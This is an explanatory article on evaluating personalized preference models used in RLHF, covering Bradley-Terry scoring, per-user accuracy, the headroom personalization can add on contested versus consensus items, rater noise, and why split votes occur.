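# Evaluating personalized preference models separately on contested and consensus items

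## How personalized preference models are scored

A preference model predicts which of two AI answers a person will prefer. To train a chatbot, developers generate many answers, score each one with the preference model, and adjust the chatbot toward answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most preference models make the same prediction for everyone. A personalized preference model's predictions depend on who is asking, so it can predict that one person will prefer the long answer to a question and another the short one.

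Researchers who build personalized models usually report a single number, the average accuracy gain over a model that treats all users alike. That gain can come from a small part of the test, and the average can improve even if the model gets worse on questions where nearly everyone wants the same answer.

### From choices to scores

The data consist of pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A prompt with its two responses is an item, and several raters may judge the same item. Some raters are annotators whom a company pays through a data vendor, and others are chatbot users who occasionally see two answers side by side.

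The scales used to collect preferences vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, with no option for a tie. Developers typically discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater preferred. Lambert also reproduces two answers with very similar content that ChatGPT once showed him, as an example of how noisy this kind of data can be.

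A reward model turns the choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form every option has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

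P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a single score, such as 4, can't be interpreted by itself.

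During training, the penalty for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for a response. If the chosen response leads by 3, the penalty is about 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the penalty is about 3.05. Accuracy is cruder because it records only which response has the higher score, so a lead of 0.1 and a lead of 5 count the same.

### One score for everyone, or one for each user

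A shared reward model has the form r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, with no input for the user. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight personalization methods, developers usually gather choices from many raters, settle disagreements by a majority vote or a similar rule, which discards the outvoted choices, and then train on the result.

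A shared model averages disagreements between raters, even when contested items stay in the data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the example of one group of users who like detailed answers and another who like concise ones. A shared model that learns from both groups rates the two kinds of answer as equally likely to win, which is wrong for every user in the example. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between A's score and B's is log(p / (1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of zero. If 80 percent choose A, the gap is about 1.4 and the model predicts A for everyone, including the 20 percent who chose B.

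A personalized model adds the user as a third input, r(x, y, u), and the formula becomes:

P(user u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

The gap can now be positive for one user and negative for another on the same item. Researchers supply the information about the user in several ways:

- They can train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone, which is how *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) builds its bank of reward models.
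- They can train one model for everybody and feed it a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the user, which the method of Poddar and colleagues infers from a handful of that user's choices.
- They can place some of the user's past choices in the prompt of a general-purpose language model and ask it to predict the next one, as He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, did with data from 32 trained annotators.

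### Accuracy for one user and for all of them

Researchers test a model on held-out comparisons, meaning choices they did not use in training. Per-user accuracy is the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which the model scores the response the user chose higher. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) formalize this procedure in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. The model adapts to a small context set of a user's comparisons, often only 5 to 15, and then predicts the same user's choices in a separate target set.

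The correct answer is always the user's own choice, even when most people chose differently. Random guessing scores 50 percent when there are two options. He et al. also let annotators answer "neutral", which lowers the score for guessing to about 33 percent.

Held-out accuracy is easy to inflate by accident. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) holds out whole conversation turns instead of single pairs, because one response can appear in several pairs and a model could remember that it tends to win. The paper also reports a fault in the code that accompanied LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Fixing the fault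 lowered accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

Accuracy can differ greatly between users. One dataset in the comparison by Dong and colleagues has eight simulated users, each a different reward model. The majority vote matches one of them on 93 percent of items and another on only 33 percent, so a shared model that reproduced the majority perfectly would do worse than chance for the second user. Dong and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each user as well as the average. They found that separate models per user worked well for this minority user, while a method based on user embeddings worked only partly.

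Personalization doesn't automatically close such gaps. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models that predict individual annotators' opinions of texts are more accurate for annotators who agree more with other people. The number of annotations a person had supplied for training made no statistically significant difference. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that more data from an unusual user won't necessarily make predictions for that user more accurate.

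The number that papers put forward is the headline gain:

headline gain = accuracy of the personalized model − accuracy of the shared model, over the whole test set

In a typical evaluation, Ryan and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, predicted visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. The model predicted 56.7 percent of the choices with no information about the user, and 62.0 percent when the prompt included a description of the user and some of their past choices. The gain is 5.3 points, although the results table gives about ±4 points for each accuracy.

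The meaning of a headline gain depends partly on how the results are averaged. If one user contributes 200 comparisons and another contributes 10, an average over comparisons mostly reflects the first user, while an average over users weights both equally.

The measured benefit of personalization also depends on which shared model is used for comparison. Eldagla and colleagues give each user a reward with a common part and a personal part. Setting every personal part to zero leaves a shared model trained on exactly the same data. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, an off-the-shelf reward model scored 64.0 percent, and the full model scored three points higher. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the gain came from fitting the common part to the dataset. With only the off-the-shelf model for comparison,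 the gain would have been wrongly attributed to personalization.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues also built synthetic users with opposed tastes. For these users, directions fitted to each user scored 91 percent, while a single direction fitted to the whole population scored 52 percent.

### Two models with the same average

Even a personalized model's overall gain over the right shared model doesn't fully describe its performance, as a small invented example shows. Three users judge the same four items, and each would make the same choices again on another day.

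| Item | Response A | Response B | Marta | Joel | Priya | Vote split (A–B) | Shared model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boiling point of water at sea level | 100 °C | 90 °C | A | A | A | 3–0 | A |
| 2. Convert a bread recipe to metric units | Complete | Shorter, omits the oven temperature | A | A | A | 3–0 | A |
| 3. Explain how a mortgage works | Six paragraphs with a worked example | Three sentences | A | A | B | 2–1 | A |
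| 4. Write a birthday message for a colleague | Full of jokes | Formal | B | A | B | 1–2 | B |

The shared model predicts the majority choice on every item and gets 10 of the 12 choices right, or 83.3 percent. Its per-user accuracy is 100 percent for Marta, who always sides with the majority, and 75 percent each for Joel and Priya.

Suppose there are two personalized models, P and Q. P correctly predicts that Priya wants the short explanation of mortgages but fails to predict Joel's taste for jokes. Q predicts both correctly. It also applies Priya's preference for short answers to the recipe, and predicts that she will choose the version without the oven temperature.

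| Choices predicted correctly | Shared model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 (6 choices) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Items 3 and 4 (6 choices) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| All items (12 choices) | 10 (83.3%) | 11 (91.7%) | 11 (91.7%) |
| Headline gain | – | +8.3 points | +8.3 points |

The two models have the same headline gain, and per-user accuracy barely helps to distinguish them, since each scores 100 percent for two users and 75 percent for the third. Priya's accuracy under Model Q is 75 percent, the same as under the shared model, but the error is now on a recipe that everyone would judge the same way instead of on a matter of taste. A chatbot that learned from Model Q might leave oven temperatures out of her recipes, while one that learned from Model P might write Joel a stiff birthday message.

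Scoring the two halves of the table separately shows how the models differ. Model P gains 17 points on contested items and loses nothing on consensus items. Model Q gains 33 points on contested items but loses 17 on consensus items, for an overall gain of 8.3, the average of the two. Model Q's 17-point drop is its consensus loss, which measures how much less accurate it is than the shared model on items where people agree.

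Which model is better depends on its use. Someone who wants to know whether a method can learn individual taste might reasonably prefer Q, but someone about to release a chatbot probably wouldn't, and neither can use the headline gain to choose between the models.

Dong and colleagues argue that personalization is unnecessary when users are unanimous, because ordinary training can capture a preference that everyone holds. On items 1 and 2, a personalized model can therefore at best tie with a good shared model. Headroom, the most accuracy that perfect knowledge of each user could add, is zero on these items. The same question arose in web search well before language models. Dou, Song and Wen (2007) pointed out in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies* that a biologist and a programmer who search for "mouse" want different pages, while almost everyone who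 searches for "Google" wants Google's home page.

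## The most that personalization can add to an item

An item's headroom depends on how its raters divide. Suppose that a share p of people choose response A, that the rest choose B, and that everyone would make the same choice every time. A shared model that predicts A is right for a share p of users, and one that predicts B is right for the remaining 1 − p, so the best possible shared accuracy is max(p, 1 − p). A personalized model with perfect knowledge of each user is always right. The difference is the headroom:

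headroom = 1 − max(p, 1 − p) = min(p, 1 − p)

This is just the size of the minority.

| Share choosing A (p) | Best shared accuracy | Perfect personalized accuracy | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

A shared model can't get past this limit by varying which response it picks. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that divide users 51 to 49. Always picking the more popular response leaves 49 percent of users unhappy every time, while picking each response as often as users prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If users split 70 to 30 in favor of response A, always picking A would match their choices in 70 percent of cases, but picking A 70 percent of the time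 would match them in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent.

The headroom of a whole test set is the average over its items. An invented test of 1,000 items, of which 800 are unanimous, 150 split 90–10 and 50 split evenly, has a headroom of 4 points. The 50 evenly split items contribute 2.5 of those points. An overall gain of 3 points would be three quarters of the headroom on this test, but only 6 percent on a test made entirely of even splits. In the earlier example with Marta, Joel and Priya, the headroom is 33 points on each contested item and 16.7 points overall. Models P and Q each gained half of that.

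The idea of measuring this gap comes from research on web search. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked people which results they personally found relevant, and collected judgments for 699 queries. They used "potential for personalization" to mean the gap between results tailored to each person and results designed to satisfy everyone. For an ambiguous query such as "mouse", a search engine can partly hedge by listing a page for each meaning, but a preference model that has to choose one of two responses can't.

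### When raters make mistakes

Real raters misread responses, get tired and change their minds about close calls. Suppose that a share t of users truly prefer A, and that each user picks the response they truly prefer with probability q and the other one with probability 1 − q. The share who choose A is then

p = t·q + (1 − t)·(1 − q)

If 70 percent of users truly prefer A (t = 0.7) and users choose the response they truly prefer 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9), A is chosen with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The best shared model predicts A and is right 66 percent of the time. A model that predicts every user's true preference is right 90 percent of the time, because it can't predict the slips. Personalization can therefore add at most 24 percentage points of accuracy on this item.

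The general formula follows from comparing the two models user by user. For users in the majority they make the same prediction, so neither has an advantage. For a user in the minority, the shared model is right only when the user slips, with probability 1 − q, and the personalized model is right with probability q. The difference is 2q − 1, and the minority's share is min(t, 1 − t), so

headroom = (2q − 1) · min(t, 1 − t)

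Applying the simpler formula to the 66–34 vote alone gives 34 points instead of 24. The 10-point excess is 1 − q, and it is the same for every item because the simpler formula assumes that a perfect model reaches 100 percent, when it can reach only q.

| Users who truly prefer A (t) | Vote split when q = 0.9 | Headroom suggested by the votes | Real headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90–10 | 10 points | 0 points |
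| 90% | 82–18 | 18 points | 8 points |
| 70% | 66–34 | 34 points | 24 points |
| 50% | 50–50 | 50 points | 40 points |

A test on which everyone agreed about every item would therefore seem to offer 10 points of headroom. If q falls to 0.5, every rater is effectively choosing at random, so the votes split evenly and the item looks as contested as possible, but there is no headroom.

There is little direct evidence about how large q is for real people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal history, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68 percent. Two answers match when both are true or both are slips, which has probability q² + (1 − q)² if slips are independent. Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.8.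 A 70–30 split in true preferences would then appear as a 62–38 vote. No model could predict more than 80 percent of choices, so the real headroom would be 18 points.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people. It is probably somewhat low, because some of them may have changed their minds and a switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice. But Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9, and they treat it as the upper limit on what they call the room for personalization. The simple formula is exact for simulated users, who are perfectly consistent by construction, but it overestimates what personalization can add for people.

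Researchers can also remove the noise before they measure disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked the same question many times. They use questions that raters answered more than once to estimate the probability that a given answer differs from the primary label, which is 1 − q in the notation above. They then compare predictions with each rater's primary label instead of the majority verdict. For detecting toxic online comments, a classifier that reproduced every majority verdict would score only 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The reported score for existing classifiers, measured against the majority verdicts, was 0.95. With the noise removed, the gap between 0.73 and 1 comes from real disagreement, and no classifier that gives everyone the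 same answer can close it.

Raters may also differ in how often they make errors. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which estimates how well any model could predict the emotions people see in a text, therefore gives each annotator a separate error rate. Barreto and colleagues give the formula that covers unequal error rates. In their game, a player picks response A or B, a user is drawn at random, and the player scores a point if the user prefers that response. Let z be the probability that a particular user chooses A, and let E be the average over users. The best expected score is max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) for a player who picks before seeing the user, and E[max(z, 1 − z)] for a player who sees the user first. The headroom is the difference between these two scores, and it is positive only if some users lean towards A and others towards B.

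Unequal error rates can change which response is the best shared prediction. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A but choose it only 60 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent prefer B and choose it 95 percent of the time. A gets only 38 percent of the votes, so the best shared model predicts B and is right 62 percent of the time, even though most users prefer A. A model that predicts each user's true preference is right 74 percent of the time. The headroom is therefore 12 points, all from the larger group.

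### Whether personalization can help where people agree

These formulas seem to support the rule that personalization can help only where raters genuinely disagree, but the rule depends on several premises, not all of which hold in practice.

The rule is exactly true when the comparison is with the best possible shared model. If everyone prefers A, then min(t, 1 − t) is zero, so the headroom is zero at any noise level. A personalized model can differ from the shared one only by predicting B for some users, which is more likely wrong than right. Doing so for a share d of users lowers its accuracy by d·(2q − 1). With q = 0.9, predicting B for 5 percent of users lowers accuracy by 4 points.

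Most consensus items have a few dissenters, which leaves a little room for personalization to improve accuracy, but that improvement is hard to achieve. Contradicting the majority helps only when the user is more likely than not to be a dissenter. If 2 percent of people dissent, the odds against that are 49 to 1, so the model needs evidence from the user's history that is more than 49 times as likely to come from a dissenter as from anyone else. If 30 percent dissent, evidence 2.4 times as likely is enough. A handful of past choices could plausibly supply enough evidence when 30 percent dissent, but would rarely do so when only 2 percent do.

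Barreto and colleagues point out that personalization also requires more training data. When all users have the same preferences, the best model that takes account of the user is no better than the best one that ignores the user. But letting predictions depend on the user gives training a larger set of models to choose from, so it takes more data to rule out the ones that fit the training set by luck. They derive an upper limit on the trained model's error and show that, in this case, personalization can't lower the limit and will generally raise it. A higher limit doesn't prove that the error rises, but it is a reason to expect no benefit and some risk.

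Actual shared models, however, are not the best possible ones. They make mistakes even on items where everyone agrees, and a personalized model may make fewer. The measured gain on any group of items has two parts:

measured gain = (personalized − best shared) + (best shared − actual shared)

The headroom limits how far the personalized model can beat the best shared prediction, but it doesn't limit how far the actual shared model can fall short of that prediction. Suppose that on a set of consensus items with no headroom, the best shared accuracy is 95 percent, the actual shared model gets 88 percent and the personalized model gets 92 percent. The measured gain is 4 points, although the personalized model is still 3 points below the best shared accuracy.

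Such a gain may arise because the personalized model trained on more comparisons or has more adjustable parameters. If its prompt includes some of the user's past choices, these also show the model what people in general like, and another person's choices might have helped as much. Gains from these sources are not evidence of personalization, because a shared model with the same data and capacity could make the same improvement for everyone. A company that mistakes such a gain for personalization might collect and store its users' histories to get an improvement that better training would have given it.

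A shared model with the same data and architecture would reveal such a gain, as one did on Community Alignment. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows why the shared model must be trained separately. In that study, a language model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six items from a user's history. The task isn't pairwise, but the same comparisons apply. The model was correct 79.4 percent of the time with the right history and 74.5 percent when the history was hidden at test time, an apparent gain of 4.8 points. But that model had learned to rely on a history and had never been trained without one. A model trained without histories reached 77.1 percent, so the actual gain was 2.3 points.

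Another common check is to give the model a different user's history and measure the drop in accuracy. In the same experiment, a random other user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, to 69.2 percent. That is 7.9 points below the model that never had a history, so most of the drop came from the misleading history, and the drop is a poor measure of the right history's value. Random users also read about different topics. When Romanova and colleagues used a similar user's history instead, the advantage of a person's own history was 3.2 points for people whose data the model had trained on. For new users it was 0.65 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

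A model can depend heavily on information about the user and gain nothing from it. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined video recommenders that learn how much weight each viewer gives to a video's images, sound and text. On three datasets, sharing one set of weights across all viewers improved accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points over ignoring the content. Six methods that gave each viewer separate weights did not consistently improve on that. One of them scored 0.69 points below the shared weights on one dataset, yet lost 4.64 points when the researchers swapped weights between viewers.

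The swap was so damaging because the method computed the weights from the same user embedding that drove the rest of its recommendations. When the researchers gave the weights a separate embedding, the effect of swapping almost disappeared. To check that their tests could detect real preferences, they also planted artificial ones in the data, and the tests detected them. They recommend reporting a comparison with the best non-personalized alternative alongside the swap. For preference models, this means a gain on consensus items isn't evidence that personalization helps until a shared model with the same resources has failed to match it. Even then, the more likely explanation is that the shared model can still be improved.

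*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalized preference models, measures headroom from the best existing reward model, not from the best shared prediction. That reward model picks the right response 75.94 percent of the time, while a language model given the list of criteria that define each user's preferences does so about 98 to 99 percent of the time. The paper attributes the gap of more than 20 points to a failure to infer what individual users want. The language model's accuracy shows that the criteria are enough to settle nearly every item, but some of the gap could come from the reward model's errors on items where everyone agrees. Finding how much of the improvement depends on knowing the user requires measuring the accuracy of the best shared prediction for each item.

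### Contested prompts with uncontested answers

The same prompt can have a lot of headroom with one pair of responses and none with another. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious and secular raters may well agree on which is kinder or better written. The vote is then nearly unanimous and the headroom close to zero, although people disagree about what a good answer to the prompt would be.

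This happens often, because language models tend to produce similar answers. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30 percent included one that stressed economic and physical security over self-expression. When the researchers asked a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values, those shares rose to 60 and 53 percent.

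Low headroom on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that its users want the same things, because the dataset may simply lack response pairs they would disagree about. A personalized model gains nothing in a test on pairs that users agree about, but it could still be useful in a chatbot that can write the missing answer. To learn that a user would prefer a religious reply, though, the model needs comparisons that include one.

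### How much people care

Accuracy counts every choice equally, however strong the preference, so headroom does too. A pair of answers that differ only in whether their lists are bulleted or numbered might split users evenly and have up to 50 points of headroom, even if hardly anyone minds which they get. Another pair might have 5 points of headroom because one user in twenty strongly objects to an answer that everyone else likes slightly better. The second pair could easily matter more to the people concerned.

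Noise partly corrects for this, because people are less consistent about weak preferences. In the repeat judgments from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for "slightly better". By the same conversion as before, these rates correspond to q of about 0.85 and 0.71. For an item with a 30 percent minority, the headroom would be about 21 points if everyone's preference were strong and 12 if everyone's were slight. The paper evaluated its models only on the "much better" choices, which makes the test more reliable but excludes mild preferences.

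Even when everyone prefers the same option, personalization can reduce the training penalty if some users prefer it more strongly than others. Suppose that half of all users choose A 95 percent of the time and the other half choose it 60 percent of the time. Everyone prefers A, so a shared model and a personalized model both predict A and are right 77.5 percent of the time, and the headroom is zero. But the personalized model can learn a score gap between the two options of about 2.9 for the users with strong preferences and 0.4 for the others, while the best shared model uses a gap of about 1.2 for everyone. Personalization therefore lowers the average training penalty from 0.53 to 0.44.

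So personalization can improve a model's scores on a consensus item without changing its accuracy. This matters when the scores are used to train a chatbot, because they determine how much brevity, for example, the chatbot will give up to produce an answer more like A. An evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss the improvement, but also reporting the average penalty for each group of items would reveal it.

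Ratings on a scale seem to be a more direct measure of how much people care, but they are hard to compare between people. *PEBS* (2026), a method for adjusting reward models to individual raters, is based on the observation that people use a 0–100 scale differently, so one rater's 70 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 90. Repeated choices avoid this problem, because how often someone picks the same response doesn't depend on how they use a scale, but they require each rater to judge the same pair several times.

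## When a split vote is a genuine disagreement

The headroom formula depends on the share of people who truly prefer each response and the chance that a person picks the response they truly prefer, but a test set usually records only votes. If five raters split 3–2, two may want something different from the rest, or all five may want the same thing and two may have misread the question. Personalization can help only if the raters' preferences really differ, so researchers need some idea of why a vote split before they call an item contested.

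### Why votes split

Personalization depends on stable differences between people. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to discuss factors to consider, and the other takes 53 words to say that it depends on the person. A rater who prefers the short answer here will probably prefer short answers at other times and on other questions, so that rater's past choices help to predict this one.

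Some votes are mistakes that the rater would correct on a second look. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who gave 47 points out of 100 to a response that only repeated the user's prompt, and on another occasion gave the same response 1 point. The 47 probably came from careless reading. If five raters compared this response with a proper answer and one carelessly chose it, the vote would split 4–1. Knowing that rater's tastes wouldn't help predict the mistake.

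When two responses are nearly tied, votes split because nobody minds which one wins. Another annotator in the same study rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A choice between two such greetings would divide a panel almost at random. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude, and knowing the user doesn't help predict such an answer.

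Habits are an exception. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. A personalized model that is given the position of each response could learn such a habit from a rater's history, which would raise its accuracy but be of no use to a chatbot.

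Raters may also read an ambiguous prompt in different ways. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes the database server's virtues, while the other acts as the server and shows a command line. Knowing the user helps if that person usually means the same thing by such requests, as a biologist usually means the animal by "mouse". It helps less when raters judge prompts that other people wrote, because they are guessing what a stranger wanted.

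Even a user's own request may reflect only what they needed that day. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model infer lasting traits from people's chats and asked annotators to check them. Of 1,225 traits that annotators marked as uncertain, 53.9 percent generalized too far from thin evidence. For example, the model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French.

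Finally, some raters miss factual errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one of two long answers. Three annotators picked the more accurate answer 76.8 percent of the time on average, excluding ties. If every rater independently had that chance on every pair, a panel of three would split on 53 percent of pairs, even though one answer in each pair is more accurate.

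Knowing the user could help predict these votes, since a historian will catch a wrong date more often than most people. But if a user tends to miss errors, an accurate model will predict that they choose the wrong answer. A chatbot trained on that prediction would give errors to the people least able to spot them.

### How common each cause is

*Diverging Preferences*, which first appeared in 2024, contains the best-known count of these causes. It uses the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a personalized model tested on that release would have had few contested items on which to show a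 gain.

The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and labeled the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

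| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A long or a short answer about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
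| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to hit a pet as discipline | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing a government | 5% | 4% |
| The model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, but their counts support a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the responses, and a split vote between two answers of different lengths will look like a dispute about length even if the raters chose at random. Their list of causes also has no category for careless votes, since "errors" refers to errors in the responses, and their selection rule removes many near-ties. The table therefore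 shows what raters could have disagreed about, but not that the same people would take the same sides again.

The proportions also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why safety disputes are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

### How shared models score divisive pairs

A shared model that fitted the votes perfectly would give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide raters evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training one model on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict each response's rating on a five-point scale. The model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most raters called a tie. When raters had strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than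 for a tie.

Training on every individual vote instead of the combined label didn't solve the problem. AUROC measures how well the size of the gap identifies divisive pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a standard Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes. A much larger public reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.400, which means its gaps tended to be larger on the divisive pairs.

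Models that predict a range of opinions about each response did somewhat better. One that predicted an average score and a variance reached 0.615 on MultiPref and predicted individual votes as accurately as the standard model, at about 66 percent. Even 0.615 is too low to sort test items reliably, so separating contested items from consensus items requires several people's votes on each item rather than a shared model's confidence.

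### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question is the most direct way to tell a stable preference from a slip or a near-tie. In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the repeat rates of 73.9 percent for "much better" and 58.6 percent for "slightly better" implied a q of about 0.85 and 0.71. That conversion rests on several assumptions:

- The two judgments are independent. A participant who remembers the first choice and repeats it makes q look too high.
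- Nobody's preference changes in three days. Any real change makes q look too low.
- Every pair has the same q. If people always agreed with themselves on half the pairs and tossed a coin on the other half, they would repeat 75 percent of their choices. The formula would give a q of 0.85, although the true average is 0.75. For an item with a 30 percent minority, that is the difference between 21 and 15 points of headroom.
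- Slips are equally likely in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found otherwise in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The sample is also small, with 46 repeats of strong preferences and 29 of slight ones. If all the judgments were independent, a 95 percent interval for q would run from about 0.72 to 0.92 for the strong preferences and from 0.5 to 0.85 for the slight ones. The difference between the two repeat rates could be due to chance (p is about 0.17). For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences, so near-ties are probably more common among ordinary pairs, and q is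 probably lower.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its preference model's 72.8 percent accuracy with the 73.9 percent repeat rate and describes the model as approaching human consistency. Under the noise model, though, the limit on accuracy is q, which is higher than the repeat rate. A slip in either of two judgments can make them disagree, while a prediction is checked against only one judgment. If q is 0.85, a perfect model would be right 85 percent of the time, and this one is about 12 points short of that.

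Larger datasets contain accidental repeats. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and classed 57 percent as non-attitudes.

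They classed another 32 percent as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Someone who would choose a response 75 percent of the time still has a weak preference, which a personalized model could use.

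These percentages cover only ratings that the researchers had already identified as inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because an inconsistency counted as a non-attitude when the text gave no reason to hold an opinion. It still suggests that a vote on a trivial exchange is weak evidence about the voter.

Researchers can also build checks into the annotation task. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were. They saw some pairs again later in reversed order, along with some pairs of identical responses. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, and identical pairs received the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, but the same checks would work for preferences, since a rater who calls one of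 two identical responses "much better" isn't reading them.

Explanations are a less reliable check. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and in a second round judged whether the explanations made sense. If no annotator who chose a label still thought their own explanation for it made sense, the researchers treated the label as an error. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours for 500 items, on top of 26 hours for the original labels.

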